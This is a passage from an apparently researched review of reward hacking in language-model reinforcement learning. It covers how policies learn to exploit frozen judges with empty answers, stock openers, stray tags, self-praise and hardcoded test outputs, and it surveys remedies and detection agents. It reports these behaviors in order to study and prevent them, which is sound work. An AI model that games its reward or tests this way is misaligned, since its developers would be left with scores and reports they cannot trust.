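The predicted steps come from a formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 earlier runs. With $x$ as the exposure, exploitation begins at about step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, perhaps simply because a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it takes off. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had received between 234 and 804 rewards by then. All six predictions in the table were too late, but within the margin of error the researchers had set in advance. The researchers attribute this to each reward making the pattern more common, so that these patterns received rewards at two to three times their initial rate.

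The formula is of little use for rare patterns. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92, so the researchers could fit the formula only to larger values.

### Why hard questions matter

All of this exploitation happened on hard problems, which were those the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, policies exploited the judge in 7 of the runs on hard problems and in none of those on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the pattern answers on both hard and easy problems, so they were no easier to fool on the hard ones.

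The difference probably comes from GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose that the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for the rest. An accepted answer then has the advantage

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one answer, $q$ is 1/8 and that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. An empty answer that the judge accepts is therefore reinforced strongly on a question that the policy otherwise fails, and weakly on one that it usually gets right.

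On easy questions, the pattern can even lose ground. Take the pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. On a hard question where the other seven answers all fail, its advantage is 2.47 if the judge accepts it and zero if the judge rejects it, because all eight rewards are then equal. The average is $0.61 \times 2.47 \approx 1.5$. On an easy question where the judge accepts five of the other seven answers, the advantage is 0.54 for acceptance and −1.21 for rejection. The average is now

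$$0.61 \times 0.54 - 0.39 \times 1.21 \approx -0.14$$

and training makes the pattern rarer.

In general, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Some patterns in the easy runs didn't spread even with exposures as high as 9.4, three times that of the first pattern in the worked example. The effect of exposure therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in their score with the average advantage of a sampled answer, the AUC on the 24 main-judge runs rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

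Their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. They also never mixed hard and easy problems, although most real training sets do.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report a related effect in programming, where policies could cheat by exploiting loopholes in the tests of their code. They compared eight ways of ordering the problems, and going from easy to hard made cheating dominant earlier than many of the others. They suggest this is because the hard problems are grouped at the end, when few honest solutions compete with the cheating ones.

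Their results also show that exposure does not reliably predict how quickly cheating spreads in different training runs. A policy that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheats. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate all changed the timing. This does not contradict Lyu and colleagues, who ranked patterns within a single run, where these conditions are the same. But it would be risky to conclude that one run is safer than another just because its highest exposure is lower.

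### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, which changes during training. In three of the six runs in the table, the policy later began to exploit the other planted pattern too, and by step 300 that pattern had replaced the first. The second pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46.

The group average explains why. At the start, the judges accepted 21% to 22% of all answers, so both patterns in run 2 were accepted far more often than average, and the more frequent one spread first. Once that pattern filled most of the groups, the average acceptance rate approached the pattern's own rate of 61%. An answer with that pattern then had almost no advantage over the others in its group, but an answer with the pattern accepted 90% of the time still did. In all six of Lyu and colleagues' runs where a later pattern took over, the judge accepted that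 pattern more often than the first.

For the better pattern to take over, the policy must also keep producing it in the meantime. Run 1 had the same judge and the same two patterns as run 2, and the second pattern even started with a higher exposure. But by the time it could have benefited, it had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first pattern stayed in place. The false-positive rate may therefore be a better guide to where a long run ends up than to where it begins, but whether the policy gets there seems to depend on chance.

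Deng and colleagues found something similar in a setting where policies had access to some of the tests that their code had to pass. Early on, most of the programs that passed only those tests were simply wrong, and few had the expected outputs written into the code. But hardcoding the outputs came to dominate training, possibly because it passes the visible tests every time, whereas a faulty program passes them only by luck.

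### Blocking one pattern

If a policy first finds the flaw with the highest exposure, blocking that flaw should push the policy towards the pattern with the next highest exposure. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge's verdict. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate pointed to different patterns, and recorded their predictions beforehand.

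In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy exploited the same pattern as before, so fixing the judge's largest flaw would have gained a developer nothing. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the original one.

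Exposure predicted the right pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong pattern, the judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. The pattern therefore had almost no advantage over an average answer, and it never spread. Four runs are a small sample, particularly since they reused the judges and, as nearly as possible, the starting policies of earlier runs.

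### Why accuracy tests miss the problem

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against both of the judges that Huang and colleagues had compared. On ordinary answers, half of them correct, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. That was also the only run in which any pattern's exposure to the original judge rose above 1.92.

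Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the flaw. Unlike the original judge's prompt, the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including the question can make a judge accept far more empty answers. For training, though, it hardly matters whether the flaw lies in the judge's weights or in its prompt.

Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect such flaws because they contain almost no answers that would trigger them. The original policy produced one of the 14 patterns about once in 9,200 answers, so a test with 1,000 of its answers would probably include none. Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.7% but accepted one kind of opener on 86% of problems. xVerify, a small model trained to return only a verdict, scored 98.5% and accepted each pattern on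 at most 0.4% of problems. Policies exploited Qwen2.5-7B in runs 3 and 4 of the table but never exploited xVerify.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reward models for reasoning in general: how accurately a model tells good answers from bad ones may not match how well it works in reinforcement learning.

### From planted patterns to natural ones

The biggest limitation of these results is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. In three runs without planting, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps, even though the judge was the most vulnerable of their four main judges and the problems were hard. In another run without planting, only 5 of 76,800 answers followed any of the patterns.

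Exploitation does happen without planting, as Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run and Huang and colleagues' experiments show. Huang and colleagues' policy was larger than Lyu and colleagues', and it wrote 8,192 answers per batch instead of 256. In 450 batches it would have written about 3.7 million answers, nearly fifty times as many as in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, which gives a rare pattern many more chances to appear and earn a reward. But in a larger batch, each reward counts for less in the average update. Since Lyu and colleagues always used 256 answers per step, nobody knows whether their threshold of about two rewards per step applies to larger batches.

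Large batches also make the audit harder. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often each pattern occurred from 4,000 sampled answers per starting policy and difficulty level. If a pattern is missing from all 4,000, its true frequency is very likely below 0.075%. Such a pattern could be rewarded at most about 0.2 times per step with 256 answers per step, but up to about six times with 8,192.

A policy may also pick up patterns from its training data, much as the policies here got them from planted examples. The self-praising science answers that Wang, Shi and colleagues reported may have begun that way. Lyu and colleagues cite a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which cheating solutions made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the cheating came back during reinforcement learning. In the six two-pattern runs by Lyu and colleagues, the share of planted examples was not far above 1%.

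This kind of audit can rank only the patterns someone has thought to include. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar in meaning to their openers and found new ones that judges also accepted, including one that fooled GPT-4o on 16% of school arithmetic problems. A larger policy might find patterns that nobody has listed.

Lyu and colleagues' experiments also cover only mathematics problems with known answers, where the judge accepts or rejects each answer and a program can check the verdict. Judges that grade essays or medical advice against a rubric give partial credit, and they often reward habits, such as padding, that can also appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues planted preferences in a rubric judge for the CHERRL experiments. The results broadly fit the idea of exposure, since policies tended to find a habit sooner if it already correlated with good answers. But a mild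 habit raises the grade only slightly, so an exposure score for rubric judges would have to measure how much each habit adds to the reward, not just how often the judge accepts it.

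## What limits exploitation while the scorer stays frozen?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy exploited, the policy soon exploited another. Researchers have therefore looked for remedies that don't depend on a list of the scorer's flaws. Most of these remedies change the training objective, the choice of scorer or the point at which training stops.

### Keeping the policy where the reward is flat

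In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters graded each reply from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. Without any safeguard, the smaller policy's grades rose sharply, but its accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to add stray brackets and new HTML tags, and the judge gave such replies high grades.

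Their remedy, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty from the average reward $J(\theta)$:

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

The gradient's length measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's weights move, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but training never holds the weights exactly there. Suppose the average reward falls by $kw^2/2$ at a distance $w$ from the top, so that a larger $k$ means a sharper peak. The slope is then $kw$ and the penalty is $\gamma k^2w^2$. If the peak is ten times as sharp, the penalty at the same distance is a hundred times as large, which steers the policy towards broad peaks.

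Flat regions should be safer because a sharp peak suggests a scoring error. Suppose two replies mean nearly the same thing, but the one with stray tags gets a 5 and the other a 1. If replies with similar meanings are similar in quality, at least one of the grades is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $P$ be the share of the policy's answer pairs that are close together but differ in score by more than $K$, and let $c$ be the most that answers so close can differ in true quality. If $c$ is smaller than $K$, the scorer's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the best possible loss by at least

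$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(c)\big)^2\,P$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Steering the policy away from such pairs lowers $P$ and removes this source of error. But the formula gives only a minimum, so a low $P$ doesn't prove that the scorer is accurate.

The table shows test accuracy on GSM8K. The last two rows replace the judge's grade with a program that checks the answer.

| Reward and safeguard | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
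|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Program, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a safeguard, training against the judge left the larger policy almost unable to solve the problems. Both safeguards prevented this. Gradient regularization worked better at both policy sizes, but it didn't make the weak judge as good as the program. The smaller policy's results are averages over three runs, while the larger policy's apparently come from single runs.

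The method adds little time. The algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same answers, and uses the difference to adjust the update. In a related mathematics experiment, writing a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds, and regularization lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried periodically replacing the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. In a summarization task where a stronger reward model served as the ground truth, the gradient grew after each reset and then shrank, and the training scorer's errors on the policy's summaries shrank with it. Resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate over reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, although one of the four policies they tested didn't improve. Weakening an ordinary KL penalty didn't produce the same benefit.

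Their main caveat is that gradient regularization may favor regions where the reward is flat but wrong. They saw no such case and knew of no scorer with this property. A judge that gives slightly more credit for each extra paragraph might have it, since its error grows gradually, without a sharp peak. In their runs, the gradient grew as hacking began, so a growing gradient could serve as a warning, but a flat error would not trigger it.

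The experiments support the method better than the proof does, partly because the theory also assumes continuous actions and a measure of distance between answers. That distance is hard to define for text, since similar answers can differ greatly in quality. In arithmetic, for example, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

### Does a stronger judge lose its flaws?

A better judge should leave the policy fewer errors to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy against GPT-4o-mini and against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the rubric items for which the policy had newly earned credit. Mahmoud and colleagues defined the exploitation rate as the weighted share of this new credit that all three models rejected.

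| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the three models before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (medical runs) | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |

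With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the new credit the policy gained late in training was false. The problem was about as bad for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate of false credit stayed roughly constant. A steady rate is weaker evidence of exploitation than a rising one, because a judge that errs at random also gives some new false credit at every checkpoint.

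The stronger judge made the same kinds of errors as the weaker one, but less often. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of false credit from the four runs. In about a third, the answer met only some of an item's several requirements. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related but different claim. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many cases as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

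A newer judge can be much harder to fool with empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tested two 2026 Qwen models and found a single serious flaw in one and none in the other, Qwen3.8-27B. Even if the policy had the planted habits, the most exploitable pattern would have earned fewer than 0.17 false rewards per step from Qwen3.8-27B, far below the 1.92 at which exploitation began in the main experiment. But the test covered only 14 known patterns, and Huang and colleagues found that the more accurate of two judges can be easier to exploit.

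A stronger judge also can't fix a faulty rubric. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward for the long medical answers that leading models preferred when given the rubric and disliked without it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that safety items in the same experiment, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider, carried 8.4% of the rubric weight, and that a policy could satisfy them by adding a stock disclaimer. Even a judge that applied these items perfectly would have to give credit for the disclaimer.

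Cost is another obstacle, since GPT-OSS-120B is much more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini. Gradient regularization may partly make up for using a cheaper judge. In Ackermann and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a weaker judge with regularization produced the same accuracy as a stronger judge without it.

### Combining several scorers

If scorers have different flaws, a text that fools one may not fool the rest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. The ensembles reduced over-optimization compared with single models, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

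*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains why averaging has this limit. Judge $k$'s error on text $y$ has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own:

$$e_k(y) = c(y) + d_k(y), \qquad \sum_k d_k(y) = 0$$

Averaging the judges' scores cancels their individual errors but leaves the shared error, $c(y)$. The judges' disagreement depends only on the individual errors, so a developer can't use it to detect a shared one. Suppose three judges overrate one text by 1.2, 0 and 0 points, and another by 0.4 points each. The average overrates both by 0.4. A developer could reduce the first text's reward because the judges disagree about it, but the second gets the same scores as a text that deserves them. A shared error is harmless only if it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

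*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training that did not use correct answers. A policy trained on GSM8K with a single evaluator improved at first, then became less accurate as its reward kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late decline in accuracy, apparently because the policy had found answers that all of them scored highly.

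The best ensemble would therefore combine judges that make different mistakes, but using different models may not ensure this. The two judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, both OpenAI models, failed in the same general ways, although this doesn't show that they failed on the same answers.

Ensembles also take more computation to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which several scorers share most of one network or developers average the weights of several reward models into one. However, sharing a network probably makes the scorers' errors more alike, which weakens the reason for combining them.

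### Aiming for the score of human text

A policy has less reason to seek out extreme scoring errors if the highest score no longer earns the highest reward. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to match the score of a text that a person wrote for the same prompt. If $r$ is the frozen scorer and $y_d$ the human text, called a demonstration, the new reward is

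$$-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

Suppose a human-written film review scores 2.5. Policy texts that score 2.3, 2.5 and 6 then earn rewards of −0.04, 0 and −12.25. The text that scores 6 would have earned the most in ordinary training, but now it earns the least. The policy therefore has a definite target score even when the scorer outputs an unbounded logit.

Rita and colleagues tested the method on the film-review task with Llama 2 7B as the policy and the positive logit of a DistilBERT classifier as the score. The policy continued the first ten tokens of positive reviews, and the rest of each real review served as the demonstration. Maximizing the score produced nearly the highest possible rewards, but a larger Llama model rated the text's naturalness close to zero. Matching the human score produced text that was about as natural as text from imitating the reviews, and more positive. A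 KL penalty also worked well with the right coefficient, but the researchers had to try several values to find it.

Another experiment used a frozen copy of Llama 2 as the scorer and rewarded text to which it assigned high probability. Maximizing this reward led to repetitive, unnatural text. Matching the probability of Wikipedia passages instead avoided this collapse and brought the average score within about 1% of the passages' average.

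The method had a weakness in summarization, where matching the demonstrations' average score did not make the policy's summaries similar in other ways. The policy's average score was 4.17 and the demonstrations' was 4.14, but the policy's summaries averaged 138 tokens and the demonstrations only 40. When the researchers also rewarded the policy for matching the demonstrations' length, its summaries averaged 39 tokens and scored 4.23 on average. This fix worked because the researchers had noticed the excess length and could measure it.

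The method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it carries over biases in how the scorer rates those demonstrations. A poor text that the scorer happens to rate as highly as the human one also gets full reward. The target can also stop a policy from improving when it still could. In the summarization task, plain maximization reached a score of 5.64 without an obvious loss of quality, as judged by another language model rather than people.

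### Stopping before the damage

Developers can also stop training before the harm from exploiting the scorer outweighs the gains. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it was highest at or near the last checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, however, the score from the three leading models peaked around the middle of training. On HealthBench, the medical policy lost a quarter of its gain between steps 200 and 450.

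A second scorer can identify the peak if it doesn't share the first one's errors, but using three leading models to check every rubric item at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, let the policy write an answer $y$, and compare that answer's probability with and without the rubric:

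$$\Delta = \text{average of } \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\ln \pi(y\mid x)-\ln\pi(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Early in training, the policy writes differently when it can read the rubric, so $\Delta$ is well below zero. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the three models' score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. That is close enough to avoid much of the decline but not to find the exact best checkpoint. Both signals depend on the rubric, so neither can detect anything the rubric leaves out.

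Human checks can catch such omissions. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, tested how consistently people recognize a planted habit. Five of the researchers labeled the habit as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from before, around and after the onset of hacking, without knowing which stage each answer came from. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average, and at least three raters agreed on every answer. But they knew which habit to look for, whereas someone monitoring an ordinary training run has to discover it first.

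### An agent that searches the training log

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to do this search. It receives the prompts, the policy's answers, the rubrics and the total reward at each step, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that may be raising the reward, writes code to count how often the habit appears, and then narrows down when it began to spread.

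The table compares estimates of the onset with the onset that the researchers calculated from the hidden scores. The range in brackets shows how the calculated onset varies with the choice of thresholds. The coding agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the same Qwen3.5-plus model as the detection agent. The fixed monitor also uses that model, but it examines only three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and can't compare steps.

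| Task | Planted preference | Onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | no alert |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | no alert |
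| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | no alert |

The detection agent found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format run, where the habit spread slowly and the onset is hard to define. Four estimates fell within the range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. The coding agent's average error was 33 steps, so the specialized procedure helped. A search cost about five cents.

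The agent identified when the change happened more accurately than it identified the cause. For the HealthBench words, it detected the phrase "feel free" but labeled the problem as growing length. An earlier version, which used a different model, compared only the first and last checkpoints of one run and placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted preference, unlike training against an ordinary judge. The agent examined finished logs and didn't propose a fix. To limit the damage, developers would have to run the agent during training and decide what to do after an alert.

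### What developers give up by updating the scorer

The obvious response to an alert is to change the scorer. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test of AI agents, describes such a change between training runs. The policy had learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, and the judge marked these actions as correct. The developers added a check on the style of the output, and the problem did not return in follow-up experiments. The scorer was still frozen within each run, but the developers had to discover the trick before they could block it.

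Updating the scorer during training could correct errors as the policy starts to exploit them. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) paused training to fine-tune the reward model on 2,000 human preference pairs, which they selected from about 75,000 existing ones for having responses similar in style to the policy's current output. They repeated the selection after more training. Between 51% and 71% of the prompts were the same in both rounds, so the selection did shift with the policy.

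The experiment compared four ways of choosing the pairs. After two rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the resulting policies' answers in 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000 pairs, two of the new policies won 55% of comparisons and the other two won 41%. The policy was a 345-million-parameter GPT-2, and no people rated its answers. The experiment measured general helpfulness, not whether the updates stopped the policy from exploiting a particular error.

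Reusing old preferences avoids the need for new labels, but it can't correct a trick that appears in none of the old responses. Correcting such a trick requires someone to judge the policy's new output quickly. In one CHERRL run, a rewarded phrase became common within about 20 steps, so if the scorer were updated every 100 steps, the whole change could happen between updates. The new labels must also reflect what the designers want, and the labels for Ziegler and colleagues' summaries didn't.

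Updating the scorer also makes it impossible to compare rewards directly across stages of training. Developers can compensate by rescoring a fixed set of old answers, or by keeping a second, frozen scorer that isn't used in the reward. The second scorer has its own errors, but training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting them.

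## How far do frozen judges behave like innate detectors?

Developers can replace a scorer once they notice a policy exploiting it, but nobody can replace the innate detectors that guide an animal's learning. The genome largely specifies these detectors, and many of them respond to simple cues and are easy to trick, yet animals mostly learn useful behavior. Comparing them with classifiers and judges may help explain when a crude, fixed scorer is good enough.

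### Simple cues and exaggerated ones

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, gave a classic example in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). In spring, a male stickleback's underside turns red, and he attacks other males that enter his territory. Males attacked Tinbergen's crude dummies with a red underside far more than an accurate model without the red. A small part of a scene that is enough to trigger the whole reaction is called a sign stimulus, or releaser.

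A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch near the tip, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) counted chicks' pecks at model heads. The patch and the shape of the bill affected how often the chicks pecked, while the shape and color of the head hardly mattered. They also made a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. The chicks pecked at it more than at a lifelike head, though it looked little like a gull. An artificial object that triggers a reaction more strongly than the natural one is called a supernormal stimulus. Oystercatchers, for example, will try to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of their own.

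These effects have been measured, though the gull evidence is less tidy than textbook accounts suggest. Tinbergen adjusted some of his early counts to correct for a flaw in the procedure, and later accounts left this out. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the work in 2009 and confirmed that chicks prefer red. Jack Hailman, in *How an Instinct Is Learned* (1969), reported that gull chicks become choosier about models as they gain experience, so even this reaction isn't completely fixed.

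A detector can respond too strongly to unnatural objects even if it works well on everything the animal normally meets. Let $x$ measure how strongly an object shows the cue. Suppose $x$ averages $\mu$ for parents' bills and $-\mu$ for other objects near the nest, with a normal spread of $\sigma$ around each average, and that both kinds of object are equally common. The log-odds that an object is a bill are then

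$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}$$

An average bill has $x = \mu$. A painted rod with $x = 3\mu$ gets three times the log-odds, although no real bill looks like that. Natural selection didn't correct this because chicks didn't encounter painted rods. The formula is only a simple model of the chick, but it also describes a basic trained classifier. Such a classifier learns to separate the examples in its training set and may give its highest scores to texts unlike any of them.

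### Cues that start the learning

Some innate detectors mainly direct attention. In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991) moved simple patterns in front of newborns. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a schematic face than to follow the same features scrambled. This preference faded in the second month.

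In *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991), Morton and Johnson explained the result by proposing that an innate mechanism makes the baby look at face-like patterns, and a separate system learns about real faces from what the baby sees. The innate cue may be even simpler than a face. Turati, Simion and colleagues found in 2002 that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the arrangement doesn't resemble a face. If so, faces attract babies because they are the most common pattern of that kind in a baby's surroundings.

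Newly hatched chicks provide better evidence that the two processes are separate. A chick learns to follow the first conspicuous moving object it sees, usually its mother. Chicks raised in the dark still come to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object, mainly because of the hen's head and neck. The heads of other species attract them too. Horn and McCabe (*Predispositions and preferences*, 1984) damaged a part of the forebrain that chicks need for learning which object to follow. The chicks lost their learned preferences but kept the innate preference for the hen.

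These innate detectors don't need to recognize a mother or a face accurately, as long as they give a learning system enough good examples to learn the details from. The nearest counterpart in language-model training is a classifier that filters the training data, as in Welbl and colleagues' experiments, rather than one that supplies the reward.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes extends this division to the whole brain, which he splits into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online introduction to the safety of brain-like AGI (last revised in 2026). Brain-like AGI is his term for a possible future artificial general intelligence that would learn by the same methods as the human brain.

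The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. According to Byrnes, it learns from scratch, so its first outputs are random and useless to the animal. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains the innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people have broadly similar learning algorithms in this account, but they learn different things partly because the steering subsystem rewards burying nuts in squirrels and social status in people.

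Byrnes also explains why the steering subsystem needs its own senses. A dark shape expanding overhead often means that a bird of prey is approaching, and mice run from it without learning to. The genome can't connect this escape reaction to the visual cortex, because each animal's cortex learns its own patterns. It can't specify in advance which cortical cells, if any, will come to represent approaching birds. But it can build a cruder detector into the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives visual input separately.

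For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. If a person finds popularity rewarding, some route must connect that concept to an innate reward, and Byrnes regards finding such routes as a major open problem.

Experiments support parts of this picture, including the mouse's reaction and the separation of innate and learned preferences in chicks, but the clean division of the whole brain is Byrnes's hypothesis. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents it as a promising guide for AI research and describes the steering part as "mostly hardwired", which leaves room for some learning there too.

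### Comparing the detectors

A commenter on Byrnes's post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) calls the analogy between language-model training and the brain "pretty strong". In language-model training, one model produces a reward from a written specification, while in the brain, hardwired circuits produce it. The commenter argues that many of the same questions arise, although the sources of the reward are very different. The table shows where the two are alike.

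| Point of comparison | Innate detector | Toxicity classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change during learning | Largely stable, but the response can sharpen or fade | None if downloaded, possible if hosted | The same, but the rubric can also change |
| Cue | A few features, such as a red patch | Mostly words and phrases | The whole answer, including its relation to the question |
| Source of its concepts | Evolution | Labeled comments | General text, applied through written instructions |
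| Input | The senses and, in Byrnes's view, sometimes the learner's thoughts | Finished text | Finished text, often with a rubric or reference answer |
| Search for its errors | Usually weak | Strong | Strong |
| Period of use | From weeks to a lifetime | The whole training run | The whole training run |

A downloaded classifier is more fixed than an innate detector. It gives a text the same score however many similar texts it has already scored, whereas an animal finds food rewarding mainly when it is hungry. The owner of a hosted scorer can retrain it without notice, so it is less fixed.

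Evolution revises innate detectors only between generations. Developers do something similar when they freeze a scorer for one run and change it before the next. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop": train the system, see what it does, change the reward or the environment, and try again. The likeness is loose because developers have to notice a fault before they can correct it, whereas evolution selects animals by whether they leave descendants.

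The toxicity classifier relies on a simpler cue than a judge does, which makes it more like an innate detector in that respect. Its network has many millions of weights, but its false alarms on the names of social groups show that it depends heavily on individual words. A judge can use the whole answer and its relation to the question, but it may still be fooled as crudely as the gull chick, since one judge accepted a single symbol as the correct answer to most of the problems in a test.

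Frozen judges and innate detectors also differ greatly in how much information they contain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which take up less than 0.8 gigabytes at two bits each. A judge with 120 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so the genome could not contain it even if it specified nothing else. The base version of BERT, a type of network used in many toxicity classifiers, has about 110 million weights and would easily fit, taking up 0.055 gigabytes at the same precision. But the genome also has to specify the rest of the body, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) Byrnes estimates that it builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. His estimate isn't based on a measurement.

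Unlike an innate detector, both kinds of scorer learned their concepts. A judge is further from an innate detector than a classifier is, because it applies ideas such as accuracy and harm, which in Byrnes's scheme exist only in the learning subsystem. It is more like a second, already educated brain than a brainstem circuit. Developers can use such a scorer because the policy's output is text. Another model can recognize an insult in the finished sentence, so developers don't have to find where the policy's own network represents insults. Evolution had no such common language for connecting one brain's learned concepts to another's rewards.

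The learners also differ, because in Byrnes's picture reward builds an animal's skilled behavior from nothing, whereas a language model can already imitate human text before reinforcement learning begins. He illustrates this with invented probabilities of a model solving a difficult mathematics problem: $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on human feedback and 30% after training on checkable answers. Learning to predict text thus multiplies the chance of success by $10^{47}$, and all the later reinforcement learning multiplies it by only 300. Byrnes warned that this balance might shift if training on checkable answers grew enough.

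A frozen scorer mostly selects among text the policy can already write. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation depends on both the judge's error rate and how often the policy already produces a pattern. An innate reward has to work earlier, when the learner can do almost nothing.

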